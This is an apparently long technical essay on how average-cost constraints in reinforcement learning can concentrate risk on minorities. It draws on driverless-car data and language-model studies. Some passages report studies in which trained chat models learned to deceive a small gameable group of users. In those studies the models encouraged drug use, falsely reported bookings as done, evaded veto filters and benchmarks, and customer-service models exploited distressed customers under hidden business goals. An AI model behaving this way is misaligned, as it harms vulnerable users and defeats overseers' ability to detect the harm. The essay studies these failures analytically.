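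Real policies usually have some information about class, and they can concentrate risk without observing it directly. Suppose a policy has only a marker that flags 20,000 people, 8,000 of them in class B. The flagged group yields about 98,500 units per expected death, against about 54,600 for everyone else, so the optimiser gives its members fast mode all year, and they use up more than eight of the ten expected deaths. Even though most of the flagged people are not in class B, this puts four-fifths of class B at ten times the limit.

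When the budget does not bind, λ is zero, and the optimiser has no reason to ration fast mode. With a budget of 30 expected deaths, everyone would get it. Class B's risk would still be 1 in 1,000, as under the tighter budget, but the budget would not be the cause. A slack budget also gives the optimiser no reason to improve safety. In the paper that discussed the two prompts, training a model that was already within its average limit did not make it any safer, although nearly half its answers were unsafe.

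Requiring the policy to serve more people can spread the benefit much more widely, but it does not cap anyone's risk. Cerulli's minimum-coverage constraint adds a bonus ν for each person treated, so the rule becomes uᵢ + ν ≥ λsᵢ. Suppose at least 100,000 people must get fast mode all year. The best policy then serves about 91,800 people in class A and 8,200 in class B, and those in class B are still at ten times the limit.

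### Benefits to other people and overstated benefits

So far, the people exposed to the risk have also received the benefit, but uᵢ in the Lagrangian is the benefit of exposing person i, whoever receives it. Suppose class B consists of 10,000 residents along a shortcut, and fast mode means driving through their streets at speed. If passengers elsewhere, or the taxi company, gain 100 units for each resident exposed, the numbers and the solution are the same as before, even though the residents now bear all the risk and receive none of the benefit.

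The outcome may be worse if the designer counts costs too narrowly. Under the convention that an episode has a cost of 1 when the system kills the person it is serving, a pedestrian's death has a cost of 0. A pedestrian's risk then carries no penalty, however large the penalty λ on passengers' risk becomes. If the optimiser could make a passenger slightly safer by endangering people on the pavement, doing so would help it meet its budget.

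Errors in the estimates can have a similar effect, because an optimiser that selects the highest ratios also tends to select people whose estimated benefit is too high. Pillai describes this as a known weakness of systems that predict each person's response and then divide up a budget. The predictive model minimises error over the whole population, but the allocation depends on accuracy near the threshold, and the optimiser amplifies any errors in the predictions.

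Suppose the true benefit to class B is 40 but the model estimates it at 100. The optimiser will choose class B as before and obtain 400,000 units of real benefit. With the correct figure, it would have chosen class A, obtained 500,000, and left everyone well within the per-person limit. The estimation error has reduced the total benefit and put 10,000 people at ten times the limit, and checking the average budget would not reveal either problem.

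Underestimating risk also raises the ratio, and it hides the harm. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) examines a standard way of learning costs from people's comparisons. Where true costs are mostly low but occasionally very high, the learned model can underestimate their average, so that an unsafe policy appears to meet its constraint. If a model estimated class B's risk at half its true value, the optimiser would count five expected deaths there and allocate the other five to a quarter of a million people in class A, making the true expected toll fifteen.

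### The utilitarian defence and what it assumes

There is a serious case for the concentrated solution because it produces the most benefit for a given number of deaths, and so needs the fewest deaths for a given benefit. The even arrangement yields 505,000 units of benefit with ten expected deaths a year. By using fast mode only for class B, the system could produce the same benefit with about five. Insisting on equal risk at that level of benefit therefore means accepting roughly five more expected deaths a year, which matter just as much when they are spread across a large population.

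The benefit an operator must give up to protect individuals varies from case to case. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wu and Shi, 2026) gives an example in which four patients each receive surgery or medication at two points in time. Surgery both times gives the highest total outcome, 30, but on average half the patients at each point do worse than they would have on medication. Using surgery only the first time lowers the total to 29 and the share harmed to a quarter. Few people would hesitate over that exchange, but the choice is much harder in the two-class example, where equal risk means giving up nearly half the benefit.

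The defence is most persuasive when the people at risk would have chosen that risk themselves. Suppose someone values her own life at V units of benefit. She gains from fast mode if uᵢ > sᵢV, or equivalently if uᵢ/sᵢ > V. This is the optimiser's rule with V in place of λ. If everyone's V were 70,000, class B would ask for fast mode and class A would decline it, so the optimiser would be giving people what they wanted.

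But the budget determines λ, while V depends on the person. If V were 200,000, nobody in either class would think fast mode worth the risk. The optimiser would still impose it on class B, because the budget allows ten deaths and using fast mode for that class gives the most benefit per death. Asking people would reveal that they reject the risk, but a constrained Markov decision process has no step for asking them.

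Consent is harder to presume when someone else gets the benefit, as with the residents on the shortcut, so the defence has to rely on compensation. With V at 70,000, each resident would need 70 units a year to accept a risk of 1 in 1,000. The total would be 700,000 units, which the passengers could pay out of their million and still gain. The optimisation counts the million whether or not they pay. With V at 200,000, fair compensation would cost two million units, more than the shortcut is worth. Residents would also have to be paid in advance, because those who die could not be paid afterwards.

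Radiation protection offers a precedent for limiting this kind of reasoning without giving it up. *The Optimisation of Radiological Protection* (2005), a consultation draft from the International Commission on Radiological Protection, recounts that in 1973 the commission adopted a cost-benefit rule, under which a dose should be reduced until the gains from a further reduction only just equal its costs. Assessors commonly summarised a group's exposure by its collective dose, the average dose multiplied by the number of people exposed. Like total expected harm, this figure does not show how the exposure is distributed. By 2005 the commission was moving towards "an equity-based system that recognises individual rights", and it recommended breaking collective dose down to show who receives it, when and where.

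The commission kept optimisation but limited it with constraints that cap individual dose. The chapter *System of Radiation Protection* in the Euratom directive on radiation safety likewise requires member states to ensure, where appropriate, that such constraints exist. For the public, they apply to the dose that individuals receive from a particular source. An operator may still trade one person's dose against another's, but only among options that keep each person below the constraint.

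## Evidence that trained and deployed systems treat a minority worse than their averages show

The threshold rule predicts that a policy with enough information about people will put its risk wherever it gains the most per unit of cost. The evidence on whether real systems do this is indirect, because none of the studies below examines a system that learned under a known cost budget.

A finding about a minority may show risk concentration, where the harm falls mainly on a few people. It may instead show only unequal accuracy, where a system makes more mistakes with some people than with others but nobody has measured the resulting harm. The published figures are often too coarse to tell which.

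### Training on the approval of a gullible minority

The clearest case of concentration comes from a simulation. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when a developer trains a chat model directly on its users' ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training, and used other language models to play users who rated replies with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. They then used Kahneman-Tversky optimisation to make replies like the approved ones more likely and replies like the rejected ones less likely. The updated model held new conversations, and they repeated the cycle until approval stopped rising.

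The experiment used about 128,000 opening situations across four settings. In the therapy setting, a user tells a chatbot therapist about a temptation such as drug use or violence. In the booking setting, the model tries to buy a ticket with a tool that fails, and the user can't see the failure. In the other two settings, users ask for advice about trying something harmful for the first time, such as smoking, or ask political questions. When every user rewarded bad behaviour, the model adopted it within a few rounds. It encouraged drug use, reported that failed bookings had succeeded, left out the drawbacks of harmful acts and agreed with extreme political views. Similar problems developed in Gemma-2 models, the largest of which was more than three times the size of the Llama model.

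Few real people would approve of a therapist encouraging their addiction, so Williams and colleagues then divided the therapy users into "gameable" users, who approved of harmful encouragement, and the rest, who did not. A language model wrote a background for each user. It was told to imply that gameable users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and that the others were independent. The chat model could see these backgrounds, but the result did not depend on their describing the user as gullible.

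When only 2% of users were gameable, the trained model still encouraged harmful behaviour in those users while giving appropriate advice to the great majority. The effect showed little sign of weakening at even smaller shares.

In the notation of the previous section, the measured benefit uᵢ of a harmful reply was positive for gameable users and negative for everyone else. A policy therefore had to treat the two groups differently to earn the most approval. Approval was also a bad measure of benefit, because the reply harmed the same users who approved of it.

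If each harmful reply counts as a cost of 1, a policy that harms every gameable user and nobody else has an average cost of 0.02. It would satisfy a budget of 0.05, and the multiplier would stay at zero. Under a budget of 0.01, the optimiser could still harm half of the gameable users. These outcomes are calculated, and Williams and colleagues did not test them because their training had no cost budget. They showed that a policy can learn to single out a small group and concentrate harm on it, but not that a constrained Markov decision process would satisfy its constraint in this way.

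The other main limit is that the researchers wrote the users' reactions themselves, so the experiment doesn't measure how many real people would reward such replies. The 2% result means there would not have to be many, though.

### Remedies and tests that missed the problem

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies, one of which was to mix ordinary safety examples into the training data. This made little difference to the harmful behaviour, even when those examples made up to three-quarters of the data.

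The other remedy was to have a second language model veto harmful conversations before the chat model could learn from them. The researchers tried a general instruction to look for harm, a written set of principles, a five-point harm scale with a strict cut-off, and a version that used the vetoed conversations as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best. In the therapy setting, the veto removed much of the problematic material, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline cases that remained. In the booking setting, the model stopped reporting false successes and instead began to discourage users from booking, which they would be less likely to notice than a missing ticket. For example, it raised doubts about the weather at their destination.

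Standard tests did not detect the change either. On public benchmarks for toxicity and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), the trained models often scored about the same as the original model, even when every user was gameable. When 2% of users were gameable, the scores did not differ. Test questions without the cues of a gameable user do not trigger behaviour that depends on those cues. Adding safety examples to the training data improved the scores but did little to reduce the harm.

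A language model judge could recognise the more blatant behaviour, but only if it was given conversations like those in training, which an outside auditor would not normally have. The chat model's written reasoning was not much help, because it almost always justified harmful replies by appealing to the user's well-being.

### How newer models treat customers in difficulty

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, tested 15 models as customer-service assistants, including GPT-6.1-sol and Gemini-3.6-Flash. In their study, the pressure to manipulate came from a business's instructions, not from training on ratings. The researchers wrote 540 everyday decisions, each with two options, and recorded which option a model recommended by default. They then gave the model hidden instructions to get the customer to choose the other option. In one example, an airline passenger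 who is short of money asks whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. Without instructions, the model recommended the refund all 20 times. When instructed to promote the voucher, it cited the passenger's tight finances as a reason to take the voucher.

The customers' messages came in pairs that differed by one sentence. In one message the customer says that money is extremely tight, and in the other that it is not an issue. Write e for the share of replies that use the customer's stated situation to push the business's option. The targeting effect is then

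τ = (e with goal − e without goal, vulnerable customer) − (e with goal − e without goal, matched customer).

A positive τ means that the hidden goal leads the model to exploit the vulnerable customer's situation more than the other customer's.

Fourteen of the 15 models promoted the business's option, and 12 exploited customers' distress or money trouble to do it. Across the nine open models, the effect was 6.7 percentage points for distress and 10.4 for money trouble. In the newest Gemini model tested, it was about 20 points for each. Whether customers had anyone to ask for advice made no difference, and the open models were slightly less exploitative toward customers who admitted knowing little than toward those who claimed some knowledge.

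OpenAI's models changed sharply between generations. GPT-4.1-mini behaved much like the open models, but GPT-5.4-mini exploited customers with money trouble 6.7 points less than those without it. GPT-6.1-sol almost never promoted the business's option to anyone. Telling a model about a customer's difficulties therefore does not inevitably lead to targeting.

The study shows unequal conduct, which is closer to unequal accuracy than to risk concentration. The models also pushed customers who had no difficulties. The researchers used invented, single-message cases and did not measure whether anyone would take the advice. Some evidence that people do comes from an experiment by Sabour and others, cited by Jiang and colleagues, in which AI advisers with a hidden objective raised the odds of participants choosing the worse option five- to eightfold. Participants still rated the advisers as helpful,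 so satisfaction ratings would not have revealed the harm.

Counting manipulative replies is also a poor substitute for measuring harm. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Jiang et al., 2026) reports that a model's tendency to manipulate did not reliably predict how well it succeeded. The experiments involved 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India and covered public policy, finance and health.

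Automated monitoring can add to the inequality by protecting vulnerable customers less well. Jiang and colleagues trained detectors to recognise exploitative replies, and the best was right 83% of the time on average. But on the open models' replies, it missed 15% to 29% of the exploitative replies to vulnerable customers, compared with 8% to 16% of those to matched customers. The researchers suggest that this is because comforting and exploitative replies use many of the same words.

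### What a compliance rate hides in a chat service

OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that 0.07% of ChatGPT users active in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. It also estimated that 0.15% had conversations with explicit indications of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so Platformer, a technology newsletter, put the numbers at about 560,000, 1.2 million and 1.2 million people. The groups overlap, and OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change such low percentages considerably.

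These figures count people in distress, not people the chatbot has harmed. Many of them would presumably have been in distress anyway. Calculating their individual risk requires knowing how often the chatbot makes things worse for them.

OpenAI's compliance figures come closer to this, since they measure how often replies meet the company's own guidelines. Between two versions of GPT-5, compliance rose from 77% to 91% on a set of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, and from 27% to 92% on difficult conversations about other mental health problems. OpenAI chose these conversations because models were likely to handle them badly, and it says the error rates do not represent ordinary use. For ordinary use, it estimated that non-compliant replies had become 65% less frequent in both areas, but it did not give the frequency itself. Clinicians who judged the replies agreed with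 one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so the boundary between a good reply and a bad one is uncertain.

A compliance rate can be accurate and still hide a group that the service treats badly. OpenAI estimated that 0.01% of messages showed signs of psychosis or mania. If a model mishandled every one of those messages and answered all others correctly, 99.99% of its replies would comply.

OpenAI avoids this problem by reporting on sensitive conversations separately, but a rate for those conversations still does not show how the failures are distributed among users. Suppose 1,000 people in crisis send 20 messages each, and 95% of the replies comply. The 1,000 bad replies could be one for each person, or 50 people could have received only bad replies. The two cases call for different responses from the developer, which can tell them apart only by counting failures per user. OpenAI's announcement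 does not include such a count, so it does not show whether the failures are concentrated among a few users.

A reply that meets general guidelines may still be unsafe for the person who receives it. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (2025) introduced U-SafeBench, a benchmark that gives a model a user's profile and tests whether its behaviour is safe for that user. The models of early 2025 did poorly. Prompting them to reason in steps before answering made them safer with little loss of helpfulness, but most remained too unsafe for real use. If a user does not reveal the profile that the benchmark supplies, the model can't adapt to it, and the same reply may carry more risk for a vulnerable person than for others, just as the same share of fast mode is more dangerous for class B than for class A.

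*Safe for Whom?* (2025) compares safety scores from a grader who knows nothing about the user with scores from one who has a profile of the user's finances, family support, health, education and other circumstances. The instructions let the grader subtract a point for users with several disadvantages and add one for users with strong resources, so up to two points of any gap between these groups could come from the instructions. The adjustment makes sense if the same financial advice is more dangerous to someone without savings, but it builds that difference in risk into the scores without measuring it. Both benchmarks give reasons to expect unequal risk, but neither tracks what happened to real users.

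### Driverless cars by road user and by city

Driverless taxis have produced much better data on actual harm, and most of it is favourable. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, compares its crashes with the number expected of human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver and had 82% fewer crashes causing injury than that estimate, counting crashes regardless of who was at fault.

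| Crashes with injuries | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Involving pedestrians | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Involving cyclists | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Involving motorcyclists | 43 | 8 | −82% |
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Between vehicles, front to rear | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| All types | about 1,023 | about 182 | −82% |

On these figures, pedestrians and cyclists have benefited more than the average suggests, and motorcyclists about as much. Rear-end crashes have fallen least, though they are still only about half as common as with human drivers. They now account for nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth of those expected from human drivers. Although the remaining harm is more concentrated in these crashes, the people in them are not a fixed group who face the risk year after year.

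In a September 2026 statement, Waymo concluded that at least 841 people had avoided injury, assuming at least one injured person in each crash avoided. This total is compatible with a higher risk for some people. Suppose one group, such as wheelchair users, would have been involved in 5% of the 93 pedestrian crashes expected with human drivers, or between four and five crashes. If all seven of Waymo's pedestrian crashes had involved that group, its risk would have risen by about half while the risk to pedestrians as a whole fell by 93%. There is no sign that this happened, but the published breakdown does not divide pedestrians by age or disability, and seven crashes would be too few to compare groups even if it did.

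An independent study confirms the overall improvement, but its results for individual cities differ greatly from Waymo's own. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American car insurers, examined about 50 million miles of Waymo's driving and found 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68% (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, 2026). The reductions were 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and only 35% in San Francisco (ABC7 San Francisco, *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco*, 2026). In Waymo's own figures for injury crashes, San Francisco has the largest reduction of the three, at 90%, followed by Phoenix at 71% and Los Angeles at 65%.

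The two analyses cover different distances and kinds of crash, and they may estimate the human crash rate differently. Waymo raises the human figures to account for injury crashes that aren't reported to the police, and acknowledges that under-reporting may vary by place. Both analyses find that Waymo's cars do better than human drivers in all three cities, but they differ on where the cars do best. Neither therefore reliably shows whether San Franciscans get more or less protection than people in the other two cities.

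### Which pedestrians a car detects and yields to

*Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested eight pedestrian detectors, which are components of driverless cars, on 8,311 street images. People had labelled the pedestrians' apparent age and sex and, for some images, their skin tone. The detectors missed children more often than adults, with an average gap of 20.14% in the proportion undetected. The overall gaps were 1.19% between men and women and 0.44% between people with light and dark skin, but at night the detectors missed women noticeably more often than men.

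The small gap for skin tone offers limited reassurance. Li and colleagues could measure it in only one of their four image sets because the European sets contained too few people with dark skin. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025), which examines how a pedestrian's pose and partial concealment affect detection, cites earlier research that found a higher miss rate for darker skin.

These results show unequal accuracy, but not that driverless taxis hit children more often, because the researchers tested publicly available detectors on single images. A car that misses a child in one image may detect the child in the next one or with another sensor. However, the researchers used only pedestrians who were reasonably large in the image and mostly unobstructed, so the test left out many of the hardest cases.

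Some researchers propose using general-purpose language models to decide whether a self-driving car should stop for a pedestrian it has detected. These models could reproduce the prejudices of human drivers. In *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding*, Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues (2026) cite American research in which Black pedestrians waited 32% longer than white pedestrians for drivers to let them cross. They gave four language models written descriptions of 3,157 street scenes in which a pedestrian was about to cross, and changed only the description of the pedestrian.

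All four models yielded less often to a pedestrian described as paralysed. Llama-3.1 yielded 95% of the time, compared with almost 100% for people with other disabilities. Qwen-3, an 8-billion-parameter model, yielded 10% of the time, compared with a typical rate of about 70%. Qwen-3 also stopped for 61% of pedestrians described as female, compared with 92% when the description didn't mention sex. GPT-4o yielded at high rates to nearly everyone, with differences of about half a percentage point. The models may have taken "paralysed" to mean that the person could not step into the road, but that would not explain the difference for women. These results show unequal treatment by fairly small or old models in a written test, and there are no accompanying crash data.

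### Stopped school buses

The closest on-road evidence to the detection gap for children involves school buses. In American states such as Texas, drivers must stay stopped while a school bus has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Waymo's software had a feature to keep its cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, a software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted the behaviour of other road users. After that, a car waiting for a school bus could wrongly determine that it was in the way and drive on. Waymo had installed a correction by mid-November and then recalled the software on 3,067 vehicles. The company knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

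The incidents continued. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus that was picking up pupils and sent a remote human assistant a question about whether the bus's signals were active. The assistant answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the NTSB, the federal accident investigator. Five other vehicles passed the same bus.

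In November 2026 the regulator began examining whether the correction was adequate. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the known incidents occurred after Waymo said it had finished installing the correction. The regulator is separately investigating a crash in which a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica. St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (2026) reports that schools have recorded 19 school-bus violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. Waymo says it has received no citation for such a violation since March.

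An illegal pass that hits nobody doesn't count toward a rate of injury crashes, so Waymo's 82% would be the same if its cars had illegally passed a hundred times as many stopped buses without a collision. The danger falls on a small, identifiable group, the children getting on or off. Comparing their risk from Waymo's cars with their risk from human drivers requires knowing how many stopped buses Waymo's cars encounter and how often human drivers illegally pass them. According to NHTSA's recall report, Waymo considered the human rate before deciding on the recall, but the report includes neither number.

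## Writing a separate constraint for every person

The most direct remedy for concentrated risk is to add the per-person limit to the optimisation problem. If rᵢ(π) is the annual risk that policy π imposes on person i, added up over all of her episodes in the year, the problem becomes

maximise total benefit over π, subject to Σ rᵢ(π) ≤ D and rᵢ(π) ≤ L for every person i.

D is still the number of expected deaths that the average budget allows, and L is the per-person limit.

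### One multiplier for each person

With fᵢ again the share of the time that person i spends in fast mode, the Lagrangian gains one term per person:

Σ fᵢuᵢ − λ(Σ fᵢsᵢ − D) − Σ μᵢ(fᵢsᵢ − L).

The new multiplier μᵢ is never negative and applies only to person i. Collecting the terms that depend on fᵢ gives fᵢ(uᵢ − (λ + μᵢ)sᵢ), so the weight on that person's risk is now λ + μᵢ. If the person's risk is below the limit, μᵢ is zero and the weight is just the common multiplier λ.

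In the two-class example, a year of fast mode gives a person in class B a risk of 1 in 1,000, so the limit of 1 in 10,000 allows fast mode a tenth of the time. Class B still offers the most benefit per expected death, so the optimiser uses all of that allowance, which accounts for one expected death a year. That leaves nine expected deaths in the budget for class A. Fast mode all year would cause 19.8 expected deaths in class A, so the optimiser uses it there for 9/19.8 of the time, or about 45%.

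| | Average budget only | Average budget and per-person limit |
|---|---|---|
| Share of time in fast mode, class A | 0 | about 0.45 |
| Share of time in fast mode, class B | 1 | 0.1 |
| Individual risk, class A | 0 | about 1 in 110,000 |
| Individual risk, class B | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Expected deaths a year, A and B | 0 and 10 | 9 and 1 |
| Total benefit | 1,000,000 | 550,000 |

Both shares lie strictly between 0 and 1, so at the optimum a little more fast mode would neither help nor hurt. The multipliers therefore satisfy uᵢ = (λ + μᵢ)sᵢ in both classes. Class A is well below the limit, so its μ is zero and λ = 1/0.00002 = 50,000. For class B, λ + μ = 100/0.001 = 100,000, so μ = 50,000.

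This μ is the value of relaxing one person's limit. Raising the limit from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000 for one member of class B would allow her another tenth of a year in fast mode, worth 10 units. The added risk would have to come out of class A's share of the budget, which would lose 5 units. The net gain is 5 units, which is 50,000 times the added risk of 1 in 10,000.

The limit saves no lives in this example. It moves nine expected deaths a year from class B to class A, where they are spread over 99 times as many people, and reduces the total benefit by 450,000 units. This is still much better than tightening the average budget until class B meets the limit, which would leave only 100,000 units of benefit.

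In *Every Sample Counts*, Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026) tested separate multipliers on language models, with one for each training example instead of each person. They compared this with a single shared multiplier on three tasks: refusing harmful requests, deciding when to call a software tool, and ranking search results. They measured how badly the worst 5% of test cases broke the constraint. Separate multipliers cut that figure from 120 to 2.4 in ranking, from 18 to 9.4 in tool use and from 0.31 to 0.09 in refusals (each task has its own units). The average objective also improved in ranking and refusals, and stayed about the same in tool use.

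They also tried tightening the average constraint, but the largest violations stayed about as large. The shared multiplier made the model satisfy the constraint by a wide margin on easy cases while it still failed on hard ones. *Feasible Learning* (2025), which also sets a bound for every training example, found that the multipliers tracked how hard each example was to fit. An engineer could therefore use the μᵢ to see whose limits are hardest to meet.

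### Combining the limits into one constraint

A million limits can be written as a single condition. Let a person's excess be max(0, rᵢ − L), which is zero for anyone at or below the limit. Then require

(1/N) Σ max(0, rᵢ − L) = 0.

No term is negative, so the mean can be zero only if every term is zero. Without the max, the condition would not protect any individual. In the concentrated arrangement, class B's excesses add up to 9 and class A's unused allowances add up to 99, so the plain average of rᵢ − L is well below zero. Taking the positive part discards the 99, so one person's unused allowance can no longer offset another's excess.

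It matters where in the calculation one takes the positive part.

| Positive part applied to | What a value of zero guarantees |
|---|---|
| The average over everyone, minus the budget | The average is within budget |
| Each person's expected cost, minus L | Every person is within the limit |
| The cost of each single outcome, minus L | No outcome costs more than L |

Pandit and colleagues penalize the average cost only when it exceeds the budget. Applying the same kind of penalty to each person's outcome is too strict when the outcome is death. A death, counted as 1, exceeds the limit L by 1 − L, so someone with a risk of r has an expected excess of r(1 − L), which is zero only if r is zero. Requiring zero expected excess would therefore ban all risk, as the almost-sure constraint does.

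To apply a per-person limit L, the operator has to estimate each person's expected risk first, then subtract L and take the positive part. Errors in the estimate can still make the excess look larger than it is. Suppose a woman's true risk is 0.8L, but the estimate is equally likely to be 0.3L or 1.3L. Her true excess is zero, but her estimated excess averages 0.15L, because the low estimate counts as zero excess and doesn't offset the high one.

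The single condition also makes its multiplier hard to tune. Training with a multiplier usually relies on Slater's condition, which requires some policy that satisfies the constraint with room to spare. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* assumes this and can then find the right multiplier by a simple search, since expected cost falls steadily as the multiplier rises. The original limits meet Slater's condition because cautious mode gives everyone zero risk, well under L. Combining the limits removes the room to spare, because no policy can have a mean excess below zero. A multiplier that moves in proportion to the mean excess can therefore rise but never fall, and it will keep rising after the policy complies if noisy estimates keep showing small excesses for people who are within the limit.

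This is partly offset because the engineer needs only a large enough penalty on excess, whereas separate multipliers have to be exact. In the two-class example, any penalty ν above 50,000 per unit of excess gives the right answer, because more fast mode is worth having for a person in class B until she reaches the limit, but not beyond it.

Pandit and colleagues prove a result of this kind for their average constraint. If no policy can earn more than R_max, a fixed penalty of at least R_max/ε keeps the violation below ε. The same argument applies to the mean excess, but a small mean is a weak guarantee for individuals. Among a million people, a mean excess of 1 in a billion would allow ten people to face twice the limit, or one person to face a risk of 1.1 in 1,000.

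### Rectified training of language models

*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* introduced Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), the best-known use of the positive part in language models, to address "safety compensation" in Safe RLHF. When the limit on average cost is zero, the earlier pair of answers, with costs of −10 and 5, passes because it averages −2.5. RePO replaces the costs with their positive parts, 0 and 5, which average 2.5, so the unsafe answer puts the pair over the limit.

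In each round of training, the model answers a batch of prompts and a separate cost model scores the answers. RePO then divides the batch. Where the answer is safe, with a cost of zero or less, training pursues helpfulness alone. Where it is unsafe, training pursues

(helpfulness − λ × cost) / (1 + λ),

and the division keeps the two parts of the batch on a similar scale. The penalty then grows by the average positive cost, up to a ceiling:

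λ ← min(λ + α × average of max(0, cost), λ_max).

The ceiling is there because λ cannot decrease. The researchers set the ceiling at 15 for one model and 80 for the other, which gives some idea of how much tuning the method needs.

The experiments trained two small models, Alpaca-7B and Llama3.2-3B, and compared RePO with Safe RLHF and SACPO, two methods that limit average cost. They measured safety with the cost model used in training and with GPT-4o evaluations on a different mix of prompts.

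| | Average cost | Safe answers, by cost model | Safe answers, by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B before safety training | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| with Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| with SACPO | −8.32 | 80.7% | 59.5% |
| with RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B before safety training | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| with Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| with SACPO | 4.12 | 53.7% | 25.0% |
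| with RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

Safe RLHF brought Alpaca-7B's average cost far below the threshold of zero, but the same cost model still rated more than 9% of the model's answers unsafe. RePO cut that to about 4%. It also raised the reward model's average helpfulness score by 1.01 for Alpaca-7B and 0.16 for Llama3.2-3B, while Safe RLHF lowered it for both models. But RePO did not meet the strict constraint it aims for, and GPT-4o judged more than a quarter of its answers unsafe.

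RePO does not enforce a per-person limit, because it constrains prompts rather than people. One user may send hundreds of prompts, and thousands of users may send the same one. A low rate of unsafe answers therefore does not measure how those answers are distributed among users, and OpenAI's compliance rates have the same limitation.

The language model costs in RePO also differ from the costs in the fatality examples because they can be negative, so taking their positive part makes a difference. Fatality costs are never negative, so taking their positive part with a threshold of zero would change nothing. With a per-person limit L, one person's unused allowance can offset another person's excess risk, so L has to be subtracted from each person's risk before taking the positive part.

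### When to draw lots

The solution to the two-class example assigns people in class B to fast mode with probability 0.1, but the operator still has to decide when to make the random draw. Suppose each person takes 50 equally risky rides a year, so each ride in fast mode adds a risk of 1 in 50,000.

| How often the operator draws | Risk in class B once the result is known |
|---|---|
| Once a year for the whole class | 1 in 1,000 for all 10,000 people if fast mode comes up, otherwise zero |
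| Once a year for each person | 1 in 1,000 for about 1,000 people, zero for the rest |
| Afresh for each ride | 1 in 10,000 on average, varying with the number of fast rides |

Before any draw, everyone in class B has a risk of 1 in 10,000 under all three procedures, and the expected number of deaths in the class is one a year. An operator who measures risk at that point can say that all three comply.

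That claim is hard to accept for the yearly draws. The policy acts on the result of the draw, so the result is part of the information x for which the limit r(x) ≤ L has to hold. Once the operator knows that a woman has drawn a year of fast mode, her risk is ten times the limit on every ride she takes that year. Giving everyone the same chance in the lottery is a reasonable way to share out a burden, but the limit restricts how large each person's burden can be.

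Researchers who work on fair allocation often settle for equal chances. In *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes*, Tu, Adulyasak and Delage (2026) use a policy to set how many people get each action, then assign the actions to people at random, regardless of who they are. This prevents systematic favouritism, but they judge fairness by each participant's expected total reward, which averages over the random draws.

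Making a new random draw for each ride keeps people much closer to the limit, though not exactly at it. The average person in class B gets five fast rides a year, but about 38% get more than five, which puts their risk above the limit once the results are known. About 2.5% get ten or more, which puts their risk at twice the limit or higher. An operator can remove this variation without losing any benefit by giving each person fast mode on every tenth ride.

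Training can also produce an unintended lottery. When μ is exactly 50,000, giving class B fast mode all year and never giving it score equally well, so the multiplier does not by itself lead to a share of 0.1. If μ is slightly lower, class B gets fast mode all the time, which puts its risk 9 in 10,000 over the limit, and μ rises. If μ is slightly higher, class B gets no fast mode, its risk is 1 in 10,000 under the limit, and μ falls a ninth as fast. The policy therefore alternates, with fast mode in about one update out of ten. Average risk over training equals the limit, but the version the engineer saves has class B either at ten times the limit or in cautious mode all year.

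Theoretical guarantees for multipliers often hold only on average. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) shows that average cost over a long training run meets its limit if the multiplier grows slowly enough, but the result does not bound the number of episodes that exceed the limit. *Constrained Learning with Universally Learnable Concept Classes* (2026) explains that for models such as neural networks, the optimal multipliers may correspond only to a mixture of several models, none of which has to satisfy the constraints on its own. Pandit and colleagues point out that averaging the parameters of a large model does not produce such a mixture. A company could instead deploy one saved version picked at random, but everyone would then get the same version.

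Hounie and colleagues avoid the alternation by adding a quadratic term to the Lagrangian. Near the limit, the added penalty per unit of person i's risk becomes μᵢ + 2α(rᵢ − L), which rises with the risk. With μ at 50,000, a member of class B then has one best level of risk, exactly at the limit, instead of a tie between different levels.

### A million people at once

Choosing a policy for a million people whose situations keep changing is difficult, even though storing a million multipliers is easy. If each person can be in one of ten states, six people have a million joint states, and each additional person multiplies that number by ten.

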